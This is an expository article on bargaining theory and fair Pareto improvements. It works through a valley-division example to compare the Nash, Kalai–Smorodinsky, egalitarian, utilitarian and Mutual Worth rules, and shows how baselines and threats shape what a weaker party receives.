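# Fair bargaining between parties of unequal power when some preferences cannot be traded

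## What a fair Pareto improvement is

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory and economics, studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements, such as an employer and a trade union, or two states negotiating over trade. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Such a change can still be unfair. Many agreements, some of them very lopsided, can be Pareto improvements on the same starting point, and a much stronger party can often influence what that starting point is. A fair Pareto improvement is, roughly, a Pareto improvement on a starting point that no party has good reason to reject, with a division of the gain that can be justified to each party.

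### Two parties and one valley

Suppose a weaker party, W, and a stronger party, S, are dividing a valley of farmland. If W gets a share x of the valley, W's payoff is u = 10√x and S's payoff is v = 100(1 − x). Each further field adds less to W's payoff than the one before, while every field adds the same amount to S's. Since x = u²/100, when W's payoff is u, S's payoff can be at most v = 100 − u².

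The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the two parties could reach by agreement. Here it consists of all pairs of non-negative numbers (u, v) with v no greater than 100 − u², because the parties can always leave land idle. Its outer edge, the curve v = 100 − u², is the Pareto frontier, where neither party can gain unless the other loses. The pair (5, 50) lies inside the frontier, because an agreement that gives W a quarter of the valley leaves W with the same 5 and S with 75.

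What the parties have without an agreement depends on whether they never met or met and failed to agree. If W and S had never met, W would farm a quarter of the valley and S would farm 52 percent. The remaining 23 percent would lie idle because it takes both of them to irrigate it. This is the no-interaction baseline, with payoffs of 5 for W and 52 for S. Now suppose that they have met, cannot agree, and S attacks. S seizes W's quarter but uses up as much as the quarter is worth in doing so, which leaves W with 0 and S with 52. This is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, including any harm the other then does to it.

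| Situation | W's payoff | S's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0 | 52 |
| Never having met | 5 | 52 |
| Agreement that gives W 16 percent | 4 | 84 |
| Agreement that gives W 36 percent | 6 | 64 |

Both agreements lie on the frontier and are Pareto improvements on the fight, but the one that gives W 16 percent leaves W with less than it would have had if S did not exist. Any share for W between 0 and 48 percent is a Pareto improvement on the fight, but only shares between 25 and 48 percent are improvements on never having met. S's ability to attack therefore adds shares below 25 percent of the valley to the range, all of which leave W worse off than if the two had never met.

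Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, draws the same distinction for humans and AI systems. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, and the theory does not require that point to be as good as what the party had before the two met. A weaker party may therefore willingly accept an efficient peace and still be worse off than if they had never met.

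John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which founded the modern theory of bargaining, avoids the difficulty by considering only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In those cases, a failure to agree leaves both parties alone, so the disagreement point and the no-interaction baseline are the same. Once S can attack, they differ, and much of the difficulty of bargaining between unequal parties comes from that difference.

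### Where the payoffs come from

The payoffs are utilities in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out how to measure the strength of a preference by choices among lotteries. W's worst outcome, no land, has utility 0, and its best, the whole valley, has utility 10. If W is indifferent between a quarter of the valley for certain and a one-half chance of the whole valley and otherwise nothing, then a quarter of the valley has utility 5, which equals 10√0.25. S is less cautious and is indifferent when the chance is one in four, so a quarter of the valley has utility 25 on S's scale from 0 to 100. The square root in W's payoff therefore represents W's attitude to risk when land is at stake, not how much happiness W gets from land.

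The 0, the 10 and the 100 were arbitrary. As Nash notes, if u describes a party's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The sum of the two payoffs therefore doesn't show which agreement is better. In the table, the totals are 88 when W gets 16 percent and 70 when W gets 36 percent. Multiplying W's scale by 20 leaves both parties' preferences unchanged, but the totals become 164 and 184, which reverses their order.

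For the same reason, these utilities do not by themselves allow comparison between persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two people who both rank a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and who would both accept, in place of Bangkok, a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Their utilities can match exactly even though Cardiff may delight one of them and be merely the least bad option for the other. In the valley, the agreement that gives W 36 percent adds 1 to W's payoff and 12 to S's, compared with never having met. Concluding that S has gained more would require a further premise about how the two scales line up, and choices among lotteries cannot supply it.

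Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a party's preferences have a utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the party either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if the party likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, the party finds some lottery over A and C exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if the party likes B at least as much as A, it also likes a lottery containing B at least as much as the same lottery with A in B's place.

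Economists usually defend transitivity by arguing that someone who lacks it can be drained of money. Such a person will trade A for B and B for C, then pay a little to trade C for A, and can repeat the cycle until the money runs out. The independence axiom is more disputed. In a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing. Many also prefer a 33-in-100 chance of $2,500 to a 34-in-100 chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66-in-100 chance of $2,400 removed from each, so anyone who holds both preferences violates independence, and no expected-utility function can represent their choices. Decision theorists still disagree about whether these choices are irrational, but a diagram like that of the valley cannot represent a bargainer who makes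 them.

Lotteries also add points to the feasible set. Nash assumed that the set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points, because the parties can always choose between two agreements by lottery. In the valley, lotteries help little. Tossing a coin for all the land gives W an expected payoff of 5 and S an expected payoff of 50, while giving W a quarter of the land for certain yields 5 for W and 75 for S. If the parties are bargaining over something that can't be divided, such as a single house or office, a coin toss may be the best they can do, and Nash allowed that it might be a fair bargain.

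### When payoff can pass from one party to the other

When one percent of the valley moves from S to W, S's payoff always falls by 1, but W's gain depends on how much land W already has. W's payoff rises by 1 if W has no land and by about 0.1 if W already has a quarter of the valley. Because W's gain varies, the frontier is a curve and the valley is a case of non-transferable utility.

Utility is transferable when the parties can use some good, usually money, to shift payoff between them at a constant rate. A party's payoff is usually written as u(x) + m, where x is whatever the parties decide on and m is the money it receives or pays. The frontier is then a straight line. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, warn against taking the phrase literally, because the parties transfer money and only appear to transfer utility. The assumption is roughly true when each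 party is so well off, relative to the sums involved, that paying or receiving them does not change how much it wants anything else. It often fails when the weaker party is poor, and the theory without transfers is then safer for that party.

One of Nash's examples shows how much the assumption matters. Bill and Jack own some small goods and value them differently. Jack's pen, for example, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If they can only barter, Nash's solution has Bill trade a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If these numbers are read as money values, the total gain is 17, and the largest possible total is 18. They would reach 18 if Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, and their gains would then be 14 and 4. From there, barter can raise Jack's gain only by shrinking the total, as handing over the ball does.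 With money, Bill can keep the ball and pay Jack 5, and in Nash's solution each gains 9. Money lets them make the total gain as large as possible and then bargain over how to divide it, whereas under barter they may have to give up part of the gain to divide it differently.

Compensation can fail because of what someone wants, or because local law or custom forbids selling something. Kaneko and Wooders describe three voters who must choose between two proposals by majority. The first proposal is worth 10 to each of two voters and nothing to the third, while the second is worth 15 to the third voter alone. If the voters may pay one another, they can divide a total of 20 in any way. If the rules forbid buying votes, the only possible results are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15), even though all three value money in the way the theory requires.

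### A baseline and a dividing rule

Although "Pareto improvement" has a precise meaning, "fair Pareto improvement" has no single agreed one, and people usually treat the two halves as separate tests. CORE Econ's *The rules of the game*, a chapter of an economics textbook, describes someone who has $100 to divide and offers the other person one cent. Accepting would make both better off than refusing, yet people in experiments around the world typically turn such offers down. The fairness of a division can also depend on facts other than its payoffs. In another of the chapter's examples, two friends find a $100 bill and one keeps all but a cent, which looks outrageous until we learn that she has just lost her job and her home and that her friend is well off.

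*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), a paper on how several parties might share control of one AI system, calls Pareto optimality desirable but not adequate, partly because it ignores what each party could get by walking away. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, treats it as uncontroversial that an agreement should lie on the Pareto frontier and give no party less than it could secure alone. These two requirements exclude very little. If S's attack would leave W with nothing, W can secure nothing alone, so the agreement that gives W 16 percent meets both requirements, as does one that gives W 1 percent.

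Several related terms do have exact definitions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change in the players' default policies that guarantees a Pareto improvement on the default outcome. If the default was a bad deal for W, a slightly less bad deal qualifies. The forum post *Cooperative Oracles* describes a procedure that first collects the "fair" points, at which no party considers itself exploited, and then picks a Pareto-optimal point among them. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) apply bargaining theory to a single predictor that must serve several groups of people. They measure each group's gain over a baseline predictor as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and show that other familiar methods correspond to other bargaining solutions, each based on a different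 idea of fairness.

Under the working definition used here, an agreement is a fair Pareto improvement if it meets two conditions. First, it leaves no party below a defensible baseline and at least one party above it. Second, it divides the gain over that baseline by a rule that one could justify to each party. An agreement can meet either condition and fail the other. If the baseline is never having met, the agreement that gives W 16 percent fails the first condition, since W falls from 5 to 4. An agreement that gives W 26 percent meets it, with payoffs of about 5.1 for W and 74 for S, but W gains only a tenth of a point while S gains 22. Whether that division is acceptable depends on the rule, which must account for the two gains being on different scales. If the baseline is the fight instead, the 16 percent agreement comfortably meets the first condition. The definition does not specify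 which baseline to use, and arguments about fairness are often about that choice.

The definition also does not require the agreement to lie on the frontier. Most dividing rules select a point on it, but CORE Econ points out that societies can face a choice between an efficient outcome that people find unfair and a fair one that is inefficient. W and S might settle on payoffs of 5.5 and 60 when the frontier would allow S nearly 70. This agreement would still improve on never having met, and W might reasonably prefer it to an efficient one that gave W almost no gain.

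This analysis rests on three groups of assumptions. The first is that preferences can be put into numbers, which requires the four axioms, including that W can compare all the options and will accept some gamble over any of them. The second is that the parties can compensate each other for losses. If W's quarter of the valley contains graves that it will not give up for any amount of other land, then 10√x is the wrong measure of what W stands to lose. The third is that each party knows its own interest and pursues it. Nash idealised his two bargainers as highly rational, equal in skill, able to compare their own desires accurately and fully informed about each other's tastes. A militarily weak party might still fit that description, but a party that cannot understand the other's proposals does not, so its signature is poor evidence that it has gained.

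## Choosing a rule for dividing the gain

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from the feasible set, given the disagreement point. To separate the choice of rule from the choice of baseline, suppose for now that W and S each get nothing without a deal, perhaps because neither can irrigate any of the valley alone. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), so each party's gain, which is its payoff minus what it would get without a deal, equals its payoff. As before, W's payoff is u = 10√x and S's payoff is v = 100(1 − x), where x is W's share of the land.

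Four rules appear throughout the literature, and they disagree wildly about the valley.

| Rule | Formula | W's share | Payoffs of W and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximise u × v | 33.3% | 5.8 and 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | equal fractions of the best possible gain: u/10 = v/100 | 38.2% | 6.2 and 61.8 |
| Egalitarian | equal gains: u = v | 90.5% | 9.5 and 9.5 |
| Utilitarian | maximise u + v | 0.25% | 0.5 and 99.75 |

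### Nash's product

Nash listed properties that a reasonable solution should have and proved that only the product rule has all of them. The agreement must lie on the Pareto frontier. It must not depend on the arbitrary units of either party's utility. If the feasible set looks the same from both sides, the parties must get equal payoffs. Nash interpreted this symmetry condition as equal bargaining skill. Finally, if the parties would choose an agreement from a large set, they must also choose it from any smaller set that contains it, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

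The proof is short, and we can work through it using the valley. When W gets a third of the land, the payoffs are 5.77 and 66.7. Since the units are arbitrary, we can rescale them so that this agreement is worth 1 to each party. The frontier becomes V = 1.5 − 0.5U², which touches the straight line U + V = 2 at (1, 1) and lies below it everywhere else. If the parties could reach every point up to that line, the problem would be symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry together would require (1, 1). The payoffs possible in the valley are a subset of these that still contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) must be the solution there too.

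The product also has a fairly intuitive meaning. When W has a third of the valley, a small transfer of land that raises W's payoff by one percent lowers S's by one percent. Beyond that point, raising W's payoff by another one percent lowers S's by more than one percent. The same holds in reverse, so neither party can ask for more without asking the other to give up proportionally more. This may be the best argument for the rule.

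Nash's rule is harder to defend in how it treats caution. If W's payoff rose in proportion to its land, as S's does, the rule would split the valley in half. W gets a third because its utility curve bends, which reflects its reluctance to gamble with land. A party that needs land to eat has good reason to be reluctant, yet the rule gives it a sixth of the valley less for that reluctance.

### Whether unchosen options should matter

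Suppose an old law forbids W to hold more than half of the valley. W's share under Nash's rule was already below half, so it stays at a third. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, W's share falls from 38.2 to 26.8 percent. That rule gives each party an equal fraction of the most it could gain, and the law lowers W's maximum gain from 10 to about 7.1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

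Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's independence axiom with monotonicity, kept his other axioms, and proved that the resulting four also lead to a unique solution. Suppose the range of payoffs open to S stays the same and, for each of those payoffs, the most W can get does not fall. Monotonicity requires that W not end up with less.

Nash's rule fails this test. Suppose W and S own a mill. If one takes it over, that party gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If they share it, each gets 75. They can also choose among these arrangements by lottery. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select sharing. A better wheel then makes possible an arrangement worth 70 to W and 100 to S. For any amount S gets, W can now get at least as much as before. Yet under Nash's rule the parties move to the new arrangement, because 70 × 100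 exceeds 75 × 75, and W falls from 75 to 70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each party gets about 77.

Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that no rule meeting the shared requirements can satisfy both principles. Which one to give up depends on what role unchosen options should play. Nash defends independence by arguing that two people who would settle on one agreement from a long list should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the others, and that this promise shouldn't change where they settle. The argument for the other principle is that someone who gives up a very good option seems to have conceded more than someone who never had one.

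The philosopher David Gauthier built his theory of fair agreement on that second thought. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he measured a party's relative concession as the part of its maximum possible gain that it gives up, and proposed that bargainers make the largest such concession as small as possible. Between two parties this picks the same point as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. In the valley, W and S each give up 38.2 percent of their maximum, whereas under Nash's rule W would give up 42 percent and S 33. (Gauthier applied the rule only from a baseline that met moral conditions of its own.)

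Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, is not persuaded by this idea of fairness. He looks for a compromise that agents who cannot communicate might all choose, and he favours Nash's rule partly because it has more support from models of actual bargaining. He also gives a counterexample in which three players divide a surplus of 1 and two of them want exactly the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives half to the pair's shared goal and half to the third player, as if the pair were one person, while Nash's rule gives two-thirds to the shared goal.

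### What it takes to compare two people's gains

Multiplying W's utility by ten makes its payoff 100√x but doesn't change W's choices, because only the units have changed. Nash's product becomes ten times larger at every division, so the same division still maximizes it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky share also stays the same, because W's payoff and its best possible payoff both increase tenfold. But W's share falls from 90.5 to 38.2 percent under the egalitarian rule and rises from 0.25 to 25 percent under the utilitarian rule.

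These shifts make sense if the numbers measure something W and S have in common, such as welfare, but not if they only describe choices. With a common measure, a gain of 1 matters as much when it goes to W as when it goes to S. Philosophers and economists call this kind of claim an interpersonal comparison of utility. Multiplying W's utility by ten then amounts to claiming that land does W ten times as much good as people had thought. The utilitarian rule therefore gives W more land, since W makes better use of it, while the egalitarian rule gives W less, since W now needs less to match S's gain.

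Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sorts the rules by whether they require comparing utilities between people. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't, while the egalitarian and utilitarian rules need a common scale. Willingness to pay is one possible scale, and it suits a division of goods between people who can also exchange money. It's a much worse measure of need when one party is poor, because a poor party can offer little money even for something it badly wants.

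Given a common scale, the egalitarian rule has much in its favour. It satisfies both independence and monotonicity, and Rachmilevitch notes that the only standard requirement it fails is that the units shouldn't matter. The economist Saglam traces the rule to the philosopher John Rawls and credits Ehud Kalai's 1977 work with a set of axioms for it and with generalising it to the proportional rules. A proportional rule keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, such as two units for W to every one for S. The egalitarian rule is the case where the ratio is one to one.

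The egalitarian rule also makes it pointless to fight over the agenda. Suppose that W and S first divide half of the valley and later bargain over the rest, with the first deal as their new disagreement point. Under Nash's rule, W ends up with 39.3 percent instead of the 33.3 percent it would get from a single bargain, and a strong party that controls the agenda could exploit this difference. Under the egalitarian rule, W gets 90.5 percent either way.

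The case for the sum comes from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which Treutlein reviews. If a social ranking of outcomes respects every preference that all the parties share and obeys the axioms of expected utility, it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and the division of the valley depends heavily on them. W gets 0.25% of the land if its utility has a weight of 1, 25% if the weight is 10, and all of it if the weight is 20.

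The rules agree at one weight, when W's utility is multiplied by about 11.55. Giving W a third of the valley then both equalises the gains, at 66.7 each, and maximises their sum. This is Nash's division, and a similar weight exists in every two-party problem with a smooth frontier. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, distinguishes comparing utilities to find the largest total from comparing them to share that total equitably. Nash's rule can be understood as using the scale on which both aims lead to the same agreement.

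That property doesn't show that 11.55 is the true rate at which W's welfare converts into S's, because the rate comes from the shape of the frontier and would change if the land were different. The usual textbook view is that a rule involves no interpersonal comparison if separate changes in each party's units don't affect it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* reports this view and then questions it. The doubt seems reasonable, since someone who calls the Kalai–Smorodinsky division fair because W and S each get 61.8 percent of their best possible gain is still comparing W with S, in percentages.

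Rachmilevitch defends ignoring the units on different grounds. He suggests that even if we could tell that S wants land more intensely than W does, we might think it unjust for W's share to depend on how strongly S feels. On this view, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules remain attractive even when such comparisons are possible, because they stop either party from gaining or losing because of the other's intensity. A utilitarian would reply that the division should depend on intensity.

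Rachmilevitch also connects the two families of rules by requiring that each party get at least the smaller of what the egalitarian and utilitarian rules would give it. For two parties, Nash's rule is the only one that meets this requirement, does not depend on units, and changes the result only slightly when the problem changes slightly. For three or more, no rule that is independent of units can meet the requirement. So someone torn between equality and total welfare has a reason to accept Nash's rule as a compromise, provided only two parties are bargaining.

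### Whether people prefer the sum or the product

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which of the two calculations better matches ordinary judgment. They asked US adults, recruited online, to advise a local health department by picking the "best compromise" from three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits for an appointment, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or extra years of life.

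In one scenario, a proposal would save one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another would save every group $51. Maximizing the sum of the savings favors the first proposal, 203 to 153, while maximizing their product favors the second, 132,651 to 10,201. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, the researchers found such conflicts in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, but when they drew benefits at random between 1 and 101, conflicts occurred about 17 percent of the time.

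The main test used 18 of the conflicting scenarios, each in four versions, with 102 participants in each of four conditions. One group saw only the numbers. The other groups saw a bar chart whose areas correspond to the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes correspond to the product, or both charts.

| What participants saw | Chose the larger product | Chose the larger sum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |
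| Area chart | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both charts | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |

Random guessing would have put each figure at about 33 percent. The product did best with the area chart, even though that chart should have helped the sum if it helped either rule. The numbers alone seem to have confused people. In scenarios where both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 percent of answers picked it without a chart, compared with 64 to 76 percent with one. Moore and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model, which favoured the product even more strongly than people did but often did no better than chance when the two rules agreed.

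This is good evidence against the plain sum as an account of what people call a compromise, but weaker evidence for Nash's rule. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the smallest benefit and to sums with a penalty for inequality, but the study did not test the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The benefits were measured in dollars, minutes or years, the same for every group, so participants did not have to decide how to compare utility between groups. They were also outsiders judging between equal groups, and a strong party deciding what to concede or a weak one deciding what to accept may judge differently.

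### Giving the stronger side more weight

Without Nash's symmetry condition, his other axioms allow a family of rules. Treutlein gives the general form, which maximises the product of the gains, each raised to a positive power, with the powers adding up to 1. In the valley, with weight p on S, the rule maximises u^(1 − p) × v^p, and W's share is (1 − p)/(1 + p). That share is one third when the weights are equal and 5.3 percent when p is 0.9.

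The best-known explanation of where a weight like 0.9 might come from is a model of haggling that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. The parties take turns making offers until one side accepts, and each refusal causes a delay that reduces both parties' payoffs. If each delay reduces them by a tenth, S needs to offer W only 90 percent of the payoff that W could get by refusing and proposing next, and W can reason the same way about S. In the only pair of proposals that fits both calculations, S offers W 29.9 percent of the valley and W claims 36.9 percent.

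The parties never haggle, because the first offer is good enough to accept. Whoever makes the first offer has an advantage, which shrinks as the loss from delay gets smaller. If each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement by only one percent, the two proposals are 33.0 and 33.7 percent, and both approach one third, Nash's division, as that loss approaches zero. Treutlein notes that the same limit holds if refusing an offer instead carries a small risk that talks break down for good.

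Unequal patience produces unequal weights. In the limit, S's weight is W's rate of impatience divided by the sum of the two rates, so if W loses value nine times as fast as S, S's weight is 0.9. When W loses nine percent a round and S loses one percent, the proposals are close to the limit. S offers W 4.6 percent of the valley, and W would claim only 5.5 percent.

This explains why an impatient party gets less, but doesn't show that it should. Suppose W is in a hurry because it has no food stored for the winter. Its poverty then weakens its bargaining position, and building that weakness into the dividing rule makes the result predictable without making it fair. S may well refuse any rule that ignores its patience, which gives W a reason to expect 5.3 percent. But to justify that share to W, S would need to explain why W's hunger should reduce its claim to land.

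Some other grounds for unequal weights do seem to justify them. If S is a community of nine people who each have the payoff v, and W is one person, then giving every person an equal weight means maximising u × v⁹, which again puts p at 0.9 and W's share at 5.3 percent. Moore and colleagues define their product in the same way, with each group's size as its exponent. The same weight could represent nine people or one well-stocked granary, so a party that proposes a weight should have to explain what it represents. It should also check that the same advantage hasn't already been counted elsewhere. S's army already lowers what W gets if talks fail, so if it also raised S's weight, it would count against W twice.

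### A rule built for very unequal parties

In *Gains from trade* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines a more unequal negotiation, between a galactic republic and a slug that owns at most one leaf. Rescaling their utilities to run from 0 to 1 and maximising the sum would devote a sizeable part of the galaxy's output to pleasing the slug. The republic would never accept this, and Armstrong doubts that it should, since the republic combines the preferences of countless individuals.

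He proposes setting each party's utility to 0 at the default point, where there is no deal, and to 1 at the outcome it would reach with complete control over the other party's decisions. The parties then choose whatever maximises the sum of the two rescaled utilities. The republic could gain only a leaf by controlling the slug, so a leaf counts as one unit for the republic. The slug could gain a galaxy by controlling the republic, so a galaxy counts as one unit for the slug. An extra leaf for the slug therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, and the republic's preferences dominate.

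Armstrong calls this the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution. It uses the same 0 and 1 as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule but maximises the sum of the fractions instead of equalising them. He argues for this change by considering parties who don't yet know whom they will meet. If the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both parties a fraction h, the largest sum is at least 2h. A party equally likely to be on either side of a bargain can therefore expect at least h on average from maximising the sum.

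Under this rule, a party can end up worse off than with no trade at all, as Armstrong acknowledges. If one possible deal would give the parties rescaled utilities of 1/2 and −1/4, and no other deal has a sum above 1/4, the rule selects it. In the valley, suppose the default is that W and S never met, with W farming 25 percent of the land and S 52 percent. With control over S, W could raise its payoff from 5 to 10, and with control over W, S could raise its payoff from 52 to 100. The rule therefore maximises (u − 5)/5 + (v − 52)/48, which leaves W with 23 percent of the valley and a payoff of 4.8, while S's payoff rises to 77. Treutlein sets the rule aside for this reason and finds the same fault in a method that equalises the variance of the parties' utilities before adding them.

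In a comment on the post, Wei Dai gave an example in which Alice and Carol value resources in proportion to their amount and Alice starts with slightly more. Alice has slightly less to gain from controlling Carol than Carol has from controlling her, so the rule gives slightly more weight to each unit that goes to Alice, and she gets everything. If Carol had started with slightly more, she would have gotten everything. Another commenter pointed out that Alice would therefore have to turn down a gift that benefited them both if it left Carol with more.

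Armstrong accepted that the jump occurs. He replied that when the possible deals lie on a straight line, any method that maximises a sum will almost always select one end of it. He thought this would rarely matter in practice, because most things become less valuable as one gets more of them, which bends the line. He also denied that the stronger party must win, and gave an example in which Alice has $1,000, Bob has $1,100 and Alice gets all the money. But Alice's win depends on Bob minding the loss of his money relatively little, and one of them is still left with nothing.

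Armstrong replied to the complaint about losses that a party which accepts the risk of losing some bargains will gain more from others. A commenter answered with an example in which Alice is equally likely to meet someone slightly richer than she is, and lose everything, or someone with almost nothing, and gain very little. Armstrong agreed that Alice should prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in this case, and said that his argument assumed complete ignorance about whom one might meet. Parties of very unequal strength can hardly be that ignorant, since a very weak party, such as a slug, can expect nearly everyone it meets to be more powerful.

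Armstrong does limit each party's loss to the most it could have gained. This protects the republic very well, because it could have gained only a leaf, but it hardly protects the slug, which could have gained a galaxy and so can lose its only leaf.

He also allowed that anyone who dislikes the risk could restrict the rule to deals that leave both parties at or above the default. In the valley, this would prevent W's loss, but W would get exactly 25 percent of the land, the share it farmed before the two met, and S would get the whole gain from irrigating the rest of the valley.

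## Deciding what each side has without a deal

A dividing rule measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, so moving that point changes the division even under the same rule. Suppose W is poorer than in the first example. Before S arrived, W farmed 9 percent of the valley and had a payoff of 3. S can farm 60 percent on its own, for a payoff of 60, and the other 31 percent lies idle until they irrigate it together.

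Let d be W's payoff if talks fail. Nash's rule picks the agreement that maximizes (u − d)(v − 60). Since v = 100 − u², this agreement satisfies 3u² − 2du = 40, and W's share depends heavily on d.

| If talks fail | d | W's share, Nash's rule | W's payoff, Nash's rule | W's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S leaves W alone | 3 | 22.9% | 4.79 | 23.1% |
| W loses everything | 0 | 13.3% | 3.65 | 15.3% |
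| S also harms W, at no cost to itself | −5 | 5.5% | 2.35 | 10.8% |

S never has to carry out the harm in the last row. W accepts 5.5 percent of the valley because that share is worth 2.35 to it and a breakdown would leave it at −5, although it had 3 before the two met. S gets 94.5 percent, compared with the 77.1 percent it would get if a breakdown left W unharmed.

Under Nash's rule, W loses 17 percentage points between the first row and the last, while switching rules in the first row changes its share by 0.2 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule softens the effect of the harm because it depends on the ratio of W's gain to the most W could gain, and the harm adds 5 to both, whatever the deal. Under that rule, W stays above its original 9 percent.

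The disagreement point is a prediction of what would happen if talks failed, while a baseline for judging fairness is a claim about what W was entitled to keep. Either number can go into the same formula, so two people can agree on Nash's rule, apply it correctly and still disagree about whether W should get 23 percent of the valley or 6 percent.

### Past holdings and present ones

Under the no-interaction baseline, W starts from a payoff of 3. The status quo is what each party has when talks begin, which differs from that baseline once S has taken something. If S seized 5 percent of the valley from W last year, W now farms 4 percent, for a payoff of 2, and S farms 65 percent. Nash's rule applied to these holdings gives W 17.2 percent of the valley instead of 22.9. Seizing five percentage points before the talks therefore raises S's share in the final deal by nearly six points.

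The status quo is a practical baseline because anyone can observe it and nobody has to establish who wronged whom. The no-interaction baseline removes the reward for seizing land, but it requires guessing what would have happened if the two sides had never interacted. Suppose S built a dam years ago that keeps W's fields from flooding. Without S, W would have less than it has now, so S could count part of W's present harvest as a gain from cooperation. After generations of trade, marriage and war, there may be no sensible way to estimate what W would have had alone.

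One alternative is the outcome when each party does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Treutlein treats it as a natural baseline and contrasts it with one that the parties shape to bargain better. S would not harm W if doing so made S even slightly worse off, so this baseline rules out the −5. It doesn't rule out theft, because S would still seize W's fields if doing so made S better off overall.

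### The expected result of a fight

Many people would say the realistic baseline is what each side could expect from fighting. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik describes two movements in a winner-take-all contest for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so a side with probability p of winning has an expected payoff of 100p.

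Both sides can do better by compromising than by fighting because neither cares equally about everything at stake. For example, the ecologists might mind losing large animals much more than losing insects, and the welfarists could concentrate on the insects. Tomasik represents the possible compromises as a curved frontier on which the ecologists get 100 − a²/100 when the welfarists get a.

Suppose the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, so the baselines are 80 and 20. In Tomasik's table, Nash's agreement then gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, which are gains of 8 and 14 over their baselines. With even odds, the same formula would give the welfarists about 61, so the worse odds lower their outcome by 27 points even if the two sides never fight.

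Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power" and that there seems to be no way around this, even if people believe everyone deserves an equal say. His example supports a weaker claim, that power limits how much the weaker side can get. The ecologists will refuse anything below 80, but the welfarists can get up to 44.7 on the frontier before the ecologists fall that low. As Tomasik notes, every division in that range is an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by demanding more once the other has fixed its demand. A further argument is needed to show that the two should settle at 34 rather than 44.

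A fight baseline also requires the parties to agree about who would win. If the ecologists put their chance at 80 percent and the welfarists put their own at 50 percent, no point on the frontier satisfies both. Tomasik lists such disagreement as one possible reason people and animals fight when they could divide the prize according to the odds. He adds that each side may have an incentive to deceive the other about its strength. The odds can also change, and he would not want a small but growing movement to settle early for too little. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell, but notes that waiting can also go wrong. Groupon, an online discount company, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

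### Choosing a threat

So far, we have taken S's ability to harm W as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier theory to cases where the parties choose their threats. Each party first commits itself to what it will do if they fail to agree, and the parties tell each other their threats. Each then independently demands a payoff. If both demands can be met together, each party receives what it demanded; otherwise, both carry out their threats.

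Nash solved this game backwards, starting with the demands. Many pairs of demands are equilibria, for the same reason as in Tomasik's example. To narrow them down, Nash supposed that the parties are slightly unsure which pairs are possible. A party that demands a little more then gains a little if the demands are compatible, but slightly raises the risk that they are not. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the demands that balance this gain against this risk approach the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over their threat payoffs.

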